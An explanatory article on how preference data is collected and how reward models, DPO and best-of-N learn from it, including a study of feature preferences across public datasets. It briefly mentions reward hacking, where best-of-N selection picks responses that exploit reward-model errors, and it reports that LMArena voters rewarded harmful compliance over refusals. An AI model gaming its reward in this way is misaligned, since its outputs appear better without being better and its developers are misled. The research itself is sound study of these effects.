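# How the collection of preference data shapes what reward models learn

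## What is preference data, and how does a reward model learn from it?

Preference data is a record of choices between texts. Each entry, called a preference pair, contains a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response somebody preferred. AI developers use this data to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers the way people like. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a second model, the reward model, on the recorded choices to give higher scores to responses that people would probably prefer. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly.

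Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats RLHF as one part of post-training, the series of steps that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Other steps use other signals, such as an automatic check of a mathematical answer. Preferences are used where no such check exists. For example, nobody can write a program that decides which of two poems about a goldfish is better, but people can choose between them. Choosing is also much easier than writing a good poem. In the chapter *Preference Data*, Lambert gives this as a core reason why RLHF works.

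### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

In *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert gives an example in which the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other says the color comes from the way light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". An annotator, the person who gives the label, picks the first response.

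The reward model that learns from this choice is usually itself a language model, with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number. It scores each response separately, given the prompt. Training adjusts its parameters to raise the preferred response's score relative to the other's. After training on many thousands of pairs, the reward model can score responses that no annotator has seen, and it takes the annotators' place. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

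The label in this example carries very little information. The winning answer is more specific and more formal, and it contains a technical term. Any of these could be the reason it won, and the label would be the same in each case, so a reward model can learn to reward a feature that nobody meant to reward.

Two OpenAI projects set the pattern for language models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts and released 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

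*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to general requests, producing InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked model outputs. The reward model's training set had 33,000 prompts, and annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time, giving 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. These pairs overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in training solved the problem. Annotators agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so a reward model cannot come close to matching their choices 100% of the time. In a separate test, reward models matched the choices of the annotators they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of other annotators 69.6% of the time.

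### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn scores from choices, a developer needs an assumption about how the two are related. Nearly everyone uses one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model gives the chance that an annotator prefers A as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

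The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, or equivalently to make this loss as small as possible on average:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

| r(A) − r(B) | Chance that the annotator prefers A | Loss if the annotator chose A | Loss if the annotator chose B |
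|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |

Training on a pair pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected response's score down, in proportion to the probability that the reward model gave to the rejected response being preferred. That probability is 0.12 when the model scores the chosen response 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 0.88 when it scores it 2 points lower. Labels to which the model gave a low probability therefore change it most, including labels that an annotator clicked by mistake.

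The reward gap between two responses is the log odds that an annotator prefers one to the other, as Stiennon and colleagues note. If three annotators in four prefer A, the best-fitting gap is log 3, or about 1.1. If all of them prefer A, the best-fitting gap is infinite, and the learned gap stays finite only because of practical limits, such as the fact that developers typically go through the data just once. The gap therefore reflects how reliably people choose A rather than how much better A is. A trivial improvement that everyone notices produces a larger gap than an important one on which annotators split. If every pair in the InstructGPT data had the same gap and annotators decided independently, agreement of 72.6% would correspond to a gap of about 1.6.

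Lambert calls the model a useful approximation. It assumes that a single score per response can explain all the choices. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits. Lambert's *Lecture 8* adds that real preferences also break this assumption because they drift while annotators work and depend on how the comparison is framed.

### Why only differences within a prompt can be learned

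The formula depends on the rewards only through the difference r(A) − r(B). Adding 5 to the score of every response to the question about the sky therefore changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss. A developer could add a different constant for each prompt and the fit would be equally good. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) states, in the language of causal inference, that the data cannot identify absolute rewards but can identify the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, given certain conditions on how collectors gathered the data.

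If a reward model gives a poem a score of 3 and an explanation of the sky a score of 1, the poem isn't necessarily better, because no annotator compared the two. The zero point is also a convention. For example, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by the annotators averaged zero.

The arbitrary constants do not harm the final language model, because the best policy is the same whatever they are. But it does matter that anything the two responses in a pair have in common tends to drop out of the comparison. If both responses to every prompt are polite, the labels contain no information about whether people value politeness. The reward model will still score a rude response, but that score will be extrapolated from other things.

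### Three distributions, three sets of choices

What a dataset can teach thus depends on which pairs are in it, as well as on the labels. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write this down as a product of three probability distributions:

P(prompt, responses, label) = P(prompt) × P(responses given prompt) × P(label given prompt and responses).

The people who collect the data determine each of these distributions. They shape the distribution of prompts by choosing whose requests to use. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models on a web page, with at most 200 per user, and over 96% of the data was in English. The collectors shape the distribution of responses by choosing which models write the candidates and how randomly to sample from them. The distribution of labels depends on who the annotators are and what the collectors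 ask them. For instance, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness when they gathered training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when they had the finished models evaluated.

Movva and colleagues use the factorization to distinguish measurable preferences from expressed preferences. A measurable preference is a feature that differs between the two responses often enough for the dataset to reveal a preference about it. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which response the annotators chose. In their example, the two responses to each prompt are either both secular or both traditional in outlook, so no number of labels would show which outlook people prefer. The loss trains the reward model to match only the distribution of labels, but the prompts and responses determine which comparisons it learns from.

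### From rewards to a trained language model

A reward model is reliable, at best, on text like the text it has learned from. Developers therefore do not train the policy for reward alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is usually the language model as it stood before this stage of training:

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference policy).

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. β controls how heavily this divergence is penalized. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty is meant to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its responses close to those the reward model saw in training.

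This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, present along with its derivation. The best policy gives each response the probability

(reference probability) × exp(reward / β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. The proof is short. Some algebra turns the objective into a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution just given. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when the policy equals that distribution.

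Because of the exponential, a small difference in reward can change the policy a lot. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and equally good, except that one contains an unwanted phrase that raises its reward by 0.2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gap means that annotators choose the response with the phrase 55% of the time. With β at 0.1, the best policy makes that response e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, which gives it 88% of their combined probability. With β at 0.05, the factor is e⁴, or about 55, and the share is 98%. In general, the share for two responses that start out equally likely is σ(gap / β), which equals the Bradley-Terry probability only when β = 1.

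The result also depends on how often the reference policy uses the phrase. If it used the phrase in 1% of such cases, the best policy would use it in about 7% at β = 0.1 and about 36% at β = 0.05. These figures assume a policy that maximizes the objective perfectly, which real training only approximates. Still, they show how optimization can turn a slight preference in the data, which would be hard to notice in any one label, into something the model does often.

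### Two shortcuts: DPO and best-of-N

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model. It uses the formula for the best policy backwards. If a policy is the best one for some reward, then that reward must equal β × log(policy probability / reference probability), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two responses, so the prompt term cancels, and the developer can put the policy's own probabilities straight into the loss:

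loss = −log σ(β × [log-ratio of preferred response − log-ratio of rejected response]),

where a response's log-ratio is log(policy probability / reference probability). Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with more force on pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. There is no reinforcement learning loop, and the policy writes nothing during training. The preference data and the Bradley-Terry assumption remain, so a feature that predicts the labels by accident can find its way into the model just as it would through a reward model. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, reports that open models such as Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, both from late 2025, used DPO or a variant of it. In his judgment it leads to a solid model but not to the best one, and most labs have the engineering resources for methods with a higher ceiling.

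Best-of-N selection samples N responses to a prompt, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the language model's parameters. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives an upper bound of log N − 1 + 1/N on the KL divergence of the output from the reference policy, or about 1.8 for N = 16. Even within this bound, selection can strongly favor a feature with a small reward advantage, because it depends only on the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps between them. In the example of the unwanted phrase, with everything else equal, the returned response contains the phrase unless all N samples lack it. The phrase appears in 94% of outputs at N = 4 and in more than 99.9% at N = 16, and these rates would be the same if it added 0.002 to the reward instead of 0.2.

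Even so, Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, proved that best-of-N is statistically optimal for win rate, which is how often people or another judge would prefer its output to the reference policy's. The proof requires a well-chosen N and a reward model that mostly orders typical responses correctly. If N is too large, best-of-N can still lead to reward hacking, where it picks responses that exploit errors in the reward model without being any better.

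### How companies gather the data

Large developers mostly buy human preference data from specialist vendors. According to the 2026 text of Lambert's book, the buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions for the annotators, and the data then arrives in weekly batches. A smaller contract might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks, and the buyer can expect to throw out much of the early data while both sides work out what they want. Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer a response on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers usually train only on which response was preferred. The responses should preferably be on-policy, meaning here that they come from the current model or a closely related one, because different models write differently. Some companies also show their users two answers and record which one they pick.

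Lambert calls preference data collection one of the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, no open model came with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. The largest recent public sets of human preferences for released models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. Vendor contracts often forbid buyers from publishing the data they buy. No one outside the companies knows how much of the data behind the latest models comes from people and how much comes from AI judges, which are models that do the annotator's job.

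The instructions are just as hard to obtain. OpenAI published the ones for InstructGPT in 2022 and later deleted them, but Lambert recovered a copy and hosts it on the book's website. He points out that OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Outsiders can compare the Model Spec with what the models do, but they cannot check whether the preference data used to train them reflects it.

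## What do widely used preference datasets contain?

The preference data behind most commercial models is private, but several large datasets are public, and many researchers and developers train on them. Movva and colleagues, at UC Berkeley and Meta, developed a way to list what such a dataset contains without deciding in advance what to look for. They released the study in October 2025 and published the final version in 2026 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. For each dataset, they wanted to list the measurable preferences (the ways in which paired responses regularly differ) and the expressed preferences (the differences that predict the annotators' choices).

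They studied seven datasets. HH-RLHF is an early collection from Anthropic, in which people compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers. In PRISM, demographically diverse participants rated answers from 21 models, mostly in conversations about values and controversial topics. In Community Alignment, annotators compared four answers at a time, all from one model. Stanford Human Preferences pairs two Reddit comments on the same post and treats upvotes as votes. PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety. The seventh dataset is the mixture that the Allen Institute for AI used to train its open model Tulu 3.

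Before the analysis, the researchers removed everything that was not in English, as well as prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions. Correctness might be the main influence on the labels for those questions, and the researchers' method probably cannot detect it. Their results therefore describe what people like in English advice, opinion, conversation and creative writing, but not how well annotators spot a wrong proof.

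### From response pairs to named features

Earlier researchers usually picked a feature, such as length or politeness, and measured whether annotators liked it. This method can only find preferences that researchers have already thought of. Movva and colleagues instead derived the features from the data, in three steps.

They start by turning each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that an OpenAI model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting one response's embedding from the other's gives a difference, d, which contains information about how the two responses differ but which nobody can read. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild d from a few ingredients:

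d ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z₃₂v₃₂

Each v is a direction that the network learns once for the whole dataset. Each z measures how much a pair of responses differs along that direction. It is positive if response A has more of the feature, negative if response B does, and zero if the feature is irrelevant. The network is limited to about four nonzero values per pair on average, which encourages each direction to correspond to one recognizable difference. The researchers settled on 32 features because larger numbers produced more repetition and did not predict the labels any better. The list is still a summary, since Community Alignment yielded 72 distinct and reliable features when the network had 128, compared with 24 at the standard setting.

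Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values of a feature and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". It does this five times for each feature, with different examples. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, then reads 300 other pairs and labels which response fits each description better, if either does. The researchers keep the description whose labels correlate best with the z values, and they drop the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant. In a typical dataset, about 20 of the 32 features pass this test. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way of summarizing data, only about five did. The average correlation was just 0.33, so many descriptions fit loosely. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and advise reading the underlying examples as well.

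Neither step uses the labels, so a collector could run both on candidate responses before paying anyone to compare them, and check whether the responses differ in the ways that matter.

The last step brings in the labels. For each feature, the researchers fit

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β × z + γ × ℓ),

where ℓ is the difference in word count. This is a Bradley-Terry model in which the reward gap is β × z + γ × ℓ, apart from the constant α, which should be close to zero because the researchers shuffled which response counted as A. Including ℓ keeps length fixed. Without it, features that merely accompany long answers look like preferences of their own. The researchers report each effect as a change in win rate: how much more often, in percentage points, the model predicts a win for a response that has the feature, at equal length.

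These effects are correlations, so annotators may have chosen a response for some other reason that tends to go along with the feature. Movva and colleagues note that a model can learn a feature even if it did not cause anyone's choice, so the correlations still help predict what a reward model will learn.

### How much the features explain

The researchers tested whether 32 features capture anything important by using them to predict the labels and comparing the result with a reward model they had fine-tuned from Llama 3.2, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They scored both by AUC, which is the chance that a predictor gives A better odds in a randomly chosen pair that A won than in a randomly chosen pair that B won. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

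| Dataset | AUC of reward model | AUC of the features | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |
| Average | 0.766 | 0.672 | 67% |

Once questions with right answers are removed from the LMArena data, a short list of traits, such as formatting and willingness to comply, predicts the votes almost as well as a fine-tuned reward model does. An earlier workshop version of the study, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that 5 to 10 concepts accounted for much of the signal that embeddings could predict.

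For HH-RLHF, by contrast, the list of features leaves out most of what the reward model learned. One reason may be that the features describe only the responses, not the prompt. When the researchers let an embedding-based predictor account for interactions between prompt and response, its AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, while the average change across datasets was under 0.01. The HH-RLHF findings below therefore cover only the smaller part of what a reward model can learn from that dataset.

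Some annotators in Community Alignment also wrote down why they chose a response. The method does not use these explanations, so Movva and colleagues could check its features against them. For 5,000 pairs, GPT-5 judged whether the explanation mentioned any of the roughly four features active in that pair. The explanation did so in 60.4% of cases, against a chance baseline of 33.3% for four random inactive features. GPT-5 counted any mention as a match, whether the annotator liked the feature or not. The test therefore supports the claim that the features capture what annotators were thinking about, but it does not check whether the method is right about which features they liked or disliked.

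People's stated preferences are an imperfect standard. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used PRISM, in which 1,396 participants said how much seven attributes of a response mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses. Their stated priorities revealed little about which concrete features they rated more highly. Specific written comments were more informative. For example, participants who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings.

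### The same instruction, different contents

PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed annotators to start conversations guided by values, but the two datasets measure different things. Responses in PRISM differ mainly in whether they engage with the question at all. When asked about abortion or religion, for example, one model gives substantive information and another declines. Nearly every response in Community Alignment engages, so the responses differ in content instead. One might recommend a luxury option and another a budget option, or one might offer practical steps and another a change of mindset.

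Movva and colleagues attribute this to how the collectors obtained the responses. PRISM's collectors sampled responses independently from 21 models, with a lot of randomness, while Community Alignment's prompted a single model for four answers with "diverse values". We can therefore learn a good deal from PRISM about how people react to refusals and tone, and more from Community Alignment about which topics and values they like in an answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that conversations in the older HH-RLHF dataset are mostly about factual claims, whereas Community Alignment has relatively more about morals and relationships, so the two datasets probably don't show the same things about agreeing with a user.

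In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) rebuilt the autoencoder to study which pairs a reward model gets right only after training on them. They trained the same reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset, so that every pair was in the training data 20 times and absent 5 times, and compared how well the models predicted each pair with and without training on it. In PRISM, the models did well in both cases when the winner was a long, neutral answer that complied fully with the request. They tended to get pairs with a very brief winner right only after training on them. In Community Alignment, the autoencoder's features hardly separated the pairs the models had to train on from the ones they didn't, probably because a single model wrote all the responses and they differ more subtly.

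Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the datasets contain more than people's likes and dislikes. In PRISM, one of the strongest predictors of how the reward models handled a pair was which of the 21 models had written a response. Each model has its own style, and the reward models came to favor the styles of models that people tended to like. In Community Alignment, the reward models did markedly worse on unseen pairs from annotators with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these annotators had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and the researchers found no difference in their English or in the topics they discussed. They conclude that the reward models had memorized something about how the collectors recruited people. The evidence for this is again correlational, and the estimates are noisy because each pair had only five held-out runs.

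### Preferences that reverse between datasets

In almost every dataset, annotators prefer structured formatting and direct answers that stay on topic. In Community Alignment, direct and practical answers raise the predicted win rate by 36 points, and writing in paragraphs instead of lists lowers it by 48 points. This selection from the results of Movva and colleagues suggests that most other preferences are particular to one dataset.

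| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfills a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
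| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 | 22% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

Participants in PRISM disliked responses that took a firm side, but they also disliked responses that refused to take any position. The researchers interpret this as a preference for models that engage with the question and present several viewpoints.

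Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so the features in the table are not strictly comparable. To compare the datasets directly, the researchers chose 12 general features and had GPT-5 mini mark which response had more of each in 10,000 random pairs per dataset. Several preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes raise the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lower it in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters strongly favor an informal, expressive tone, while a dislike of that tone is the largest effect in PRISM. Reddit users prefer a critical stance that emphasizes harms, while Community Alignment's annotators disfavor it.

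Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions about tone with a different method. In *Feedback Forensics*, they wrote a list of personality traits and had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark which response in a pair showed more of each. They then measured how far those marks agreed with the human votes beyond chance, and multiplied the result by the share of pairs where the trait applied. In 10,000 LMArena conversations, more structured formatting scored 0.17, verbosity 0.16 and refusing to answer −0.05. PRISM's participants also preferred long and confident answers, but they favored politer and less casual language. The refusal score can't be compared directly with the 31 points above, because the multiplication shrinks the score of any trait that few pairs contain, however strongly people react to it.

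These reversals matter because developers often pool datasets. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) trains on RLHFlow, a widely used mixture of about 796,000 pairs. These include about 115,000 from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, 93,000 from Reddit and 27,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF. The mixture therefore includes preferences from people who enjoy jokes and from people who mark them down.

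What a reward model learns from conflicting preferences depends on whether it can distinguish their sources. Suppose jokes win 60% of otherwise equal comparisons in one dataset and 40% in another, and both contribute the same number of pairs. A reward model that cannot distinguish the datasets fits them best by scoring responses with and without jokes equally, just as it would if annotators had no preference about jokes. If it can distinguish them, perhaps because a Reddit post looks unlike a request to an assistant, it can learn both preferences, and its score for a joke in a new conversation will depend on which source that conversation resembles. Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or influence a model in unexpected ways, but they did not train a model on such a mixture to see which happens.

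### Why annotators punished sustainability

When researchers examined the response pairs behind the 34-point penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment, they found that sustainability lost because it was irrelevant to what users had asked for. One user, a beginner, wanted help building a website. The chosen answer began with the site's purpose and audience, while the rejected one began with the environmental impact of web hosting. Another user wanted an elegant outfit for a formal event and got a recommendation to rent or buy secondhand. The penalty is therefore weak evidence that annotators did not care about the environment, and 75% of them described themselves as politically center or left-leaning.

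This reading is plausible, but it is based on examples. In the same study, the effect of the sustainability feature varies significantly with annotators' politics and country, which we would not expect if only relevance mattered. Both could be true if the digression annoyed most annotators, but some more than others.

Training on these pairs would strongly push a reward model to lower its score when an answer mentions sustainability. Whether it would also do so when a user asks about home insulation depends on how it generalizes, and the dataset may have few pairs that would correct it. The regression cannot answer this question because it gives each feature a single weight for the whole dataset. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) makes the same criticism of work with sparse autoencoders in general, and adds that features learned separately from the reward may not matter to anyone's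 preferences. Movva and colleagues keep the two separate partly on purpose, because they want to know what a dataset could measure as well as what people chose, but the fixed weights are a real limitation.

HH-RLHF carries a similar risk. Its annotators disliked responses that expressed uncertainty, presumably because they wanted an answer where one was available. A reward model could learn the cruder rule that expressing uncertainty is always bad. Movva and colleagues connect this preference with earlier findings that training on HH-RLHF makes models overconfident.

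### Unsafe votes on LMArena, and a repair

On LMArena, three of the five features with the largest effects concern safety. Refusing a request had the largest effect, lowering the win rate by 31 points. The researchers read the pairs where this feature was strongest to check whether voters were reacting to refusals of harmless questions. In those pairs, one model had correctly refused a toxic request, and the other had often written something harmful or sexually explicit. Voters almost always chose the model that complied. Avoiding sexual content also lowered the win rate by 14 points, and this effect did not change when the researchers removed all pairs containing an explicit refusal.

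The autoencoder gives every pair a value for every feature, so it can also be used to find the labels responsible for a given preference. Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature and flipped their labels, so that the refusal counted as preferred. They trained one reward model on the original labels and another on the corrected ones, and tested both on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of cases where one response is known to be better. On the safety questions, where guessing gives 25%, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Changes in accuracy on everything else, including mathematics and following instructions, were within the margin of error.

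The starting figure of 8.9% may be the more important one, because a reward model that scores this low has learned the wrong preference and does far worse than one that had learned nothing about safety. Correcting 1,000 labels, in a dataset drawn from releases of about 100,000 and 140,000 votes, raised the score substantially. But the corrected model still picks the safe answer less than half the time, and the researchers tested only the reward models and didn't use either to train a language model. Flipping labels also replaces the voters' judgment with the developer's. Few people would object when the request is for harmful content, but the same procedure could overrule annotators on matters where they are right.

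LMArena is better known as a ranking of models than as training data, and the flipped labels also change that ranking. After the correction, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on LMArena's Elo scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Newer and higher-ranked models tended to lose the most points, which the researchers interpret as a sign that these models refuse less often.

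Another way to look for doubtful labels is to score both responses in a pair with a reward model that was not trained on the dataset. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) does this for popular DPO datasets and finds that the rejected response scores higher in a noticeable share of pairs. In these pairs, either the label or the score could be wrong, since the independent reward model was also trained on human or AI labels. The check also does not show what the doubtful pairs have in common, and the LMArena repair depended on knowing that.

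### Paragraphs or lists

All the effects so far are averages over annotators. Community Alignment records who gave each label, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much weight each annotator gives a feature, assuming that these weights are normally distributed. A wide distribution means that annotators disagree about the feature.

Annotators disagree most about writing in paragraphs instead of lists. This feature's average weight is −0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.42 between annotators, almost twice that of the next feature. Most people prefer lists, but the researchers estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs. With a single reward model, this minority will get lists, and the average effect of −48 points does not show that the minority exists. The preference also varies with age, gender and education. Preferences about other features vary with politics, most clearly a dislike of cultural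 or spiritual reflections in place of practical details.

The researchers then adjusted the reward for individual annotators, but only the weight on paragraphs. They fitted shared weights on the annotators with the fewest labels. For each of the others, they learned a personal paragraph weight from up to 16 conversations and kept every other weight fixed. With 16 conversations, prediction improved by 1.1% in AUC. When fewer were available, choosing those whose two responses differed most in format helped.

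That is a small gain, and a method that personalizes everything at once might well achieve more. The argument for personalizing only some preferences is that people can safely get the format they like, whereas a model that learns each user's politics may tell them what they already believe. Named features let a developer choose which preferences to personalize. Of the seven datasets, only Community Alignment had enough labels per person to try this, and even there the labels were too sparse to fit many features at once.

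### Asking a language model, or opening the reward model

An older method with the same purpose, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), works entirely through prompts. A language model can label pairs by following a written list of principles, called a constitution. This method does the reverse and looks for the short list of principles that best reproduces existing labels. A language model reads each pair with its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as preferring the politer answer. The program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. It then tests how often following each principle leads to the response the annotator chose, and returns the few that match most often.

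"Inverse Constitutional AI" extracts a constitution, or list of written principles, from preference labels. It tests the method on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 human comparisons, with all the labels reversed so that a model's usual preferences would be wrong. GPT-4o agreed with 34% of the reversed labels on its own and with 61% when it followed the extracted principles. The paper describes the constitution as a lossy summary of the labels and says that quite different constitutions might reproduce them about equally well.

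Movva and colleagues compared ten features from their own method with ten principles from Inverse Constitutional AI on each of five datasets. Of the 50 features, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles tended to be general, such as answering with creativity and clarity, and they missed the votes against refusals on LMArena. They did better on PKU-SafeRLHF, where 8 principles and 4 features were significant when both sets were included in one regression. The comparison comes from the developers of one of the two methods, who suggest using both. Inverse Constitutional AI does not look for measurable preferences, because it starts from the labels.

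Other researchers study the features inside a trained reward model instead of the dataset. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, an early example, is a 2024 blog post by Logan Riggs about a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF. Riggs removed features one at a time and recorded how the reward changed. The model gave lower rewards for web addresses and the phrase "I don't know", and higher rewards for thanking the user or conceding that the user was right. In most of the tests, removing the features accounted for only part of the difference in reward. Riggs also examined only the 2,000 pairs where the model's scores differed most.

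The penalty for web addresses is consistent with the HH-RLHF data. A reader of the post counted the pairs in which only one response contains "https://". That response was preferred in 199 pairs and rejected in 940. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those pairs alone would score responses with web addresses lower by log(940/199), or about 1.6. For "I don't know", the counts were 165 and 230, which gives a gap of about 0.3.

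Later work builds on this idea. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced *SARM*, a reward model with an autoencoder inside it, so that each reward is a weighted sum of features. A developer can change one weight without changing the others. *SAFER* (2025) searches a reward model for features related to safety. *SteerRM* (2026) compares versions of the same answer in different formats to find the features that respond to format, then suppresses those features whenever the model gives a score, with no retraining.

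Features found inside a reward model are evidence of what it learned, while a list of the dataset's contents can only suggest this. But researchers can search for these features only after the collectors have paid for the labels, and the search cannot reveal a preference that annotators had no way to express by choosing among the responses they were shown.

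## How do the prompts and candidate responses limit what can be learned?

Collectors settle two things before any annotator makes a choice: which requests the dataset contains, and which answers compete for each one.

### Where the prompts come from

Some collectors take prompts from a product's users, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. These prompts are realistic, but they leave out people who don't use the product and tasks that its users have given up on.

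Other collectors ask annotators to write the prompts, and annotators write about whatever the instructions bring to mind. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that they reused PRISM's guidance when they built the Community Alignment dataset at Meta. That guidance told people to talk to the model about something important to them, such as work, religion, family or politics. Few annotators who read it are likely to ask for help with practical tasks such as making a spreadsheet.

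Prompts of this kind also make it hard to compare annotators. In HH-RLHF and PRISM, each prompt has only one annotator, so two people's choices may differ because of their tastes or because of their prompts. Community Alignment therefore also includes prompts that the researchers fixed in advance, and 2,582 of its prompts have at least ten annotators each. But people then judge answers to questions they didn't ask. In discussing a survey with the same design, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people might apply different criteria to their own questions.

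Lambert lists a related open question, which he credits to the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote the prompt should also label the answers. Writers may reward an answer for agreeing with them, so that their views influence both the prompt and the label. Having someone else label the answers avoids this, but it makes long conversations impractical, because the next message has to come from someone who is waiting for the answer.

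Collectors can also construct a prompt so that they know which response to label as preferred without having anyone compare the two. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for a poem about a goldfish, with each sentence starting with the letter g. A model writes one poem with this constraint and one without it, and the first is labeled as preferred. Such pairs are meant to teach a model to follow constraints rather than to write better poems. But Lambert also thought the unconstrained poem was weaker, so this pair differs in more than the constraint.

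The subject matter of a dataset can matter more than its size. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) trained reward models on four public preference datasets and tested them on the benchmark RewardBench. Models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF did best on safety at every sample size, and 10,000 examples from it gave better safety results than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF was best for reasoning, and UltraFeedback, in which an AI judge rated answers from many models, was best for chat. The datasets also differ in their responses and annotators, so the prompts only partly explain these results.

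### How different should two responses be?

The Bradley-Terry model gives a partial answer. Suppose that the reward depends on a single feature with weight w, and that the two responses differ by d in that feature. The better one wins with probability p = σ(w × d). Statisticians measure how much one label reveals about w by its Fisher information, which here is

information = d² × p × (1 − p).

With w = 1, this gives:

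| Difference d | Chance that the better response wins | Information in one label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.002 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005 |

When two responses are nearly identical, the label is close to a coin toss, so we learn little from it. If d is the difference in reward between the responses, it takes about 175 labels at d = 0.1 to learn as much as from one label at d = 2.4. We also learn little when the responses are extremely unequal, because the label is easy to predict.

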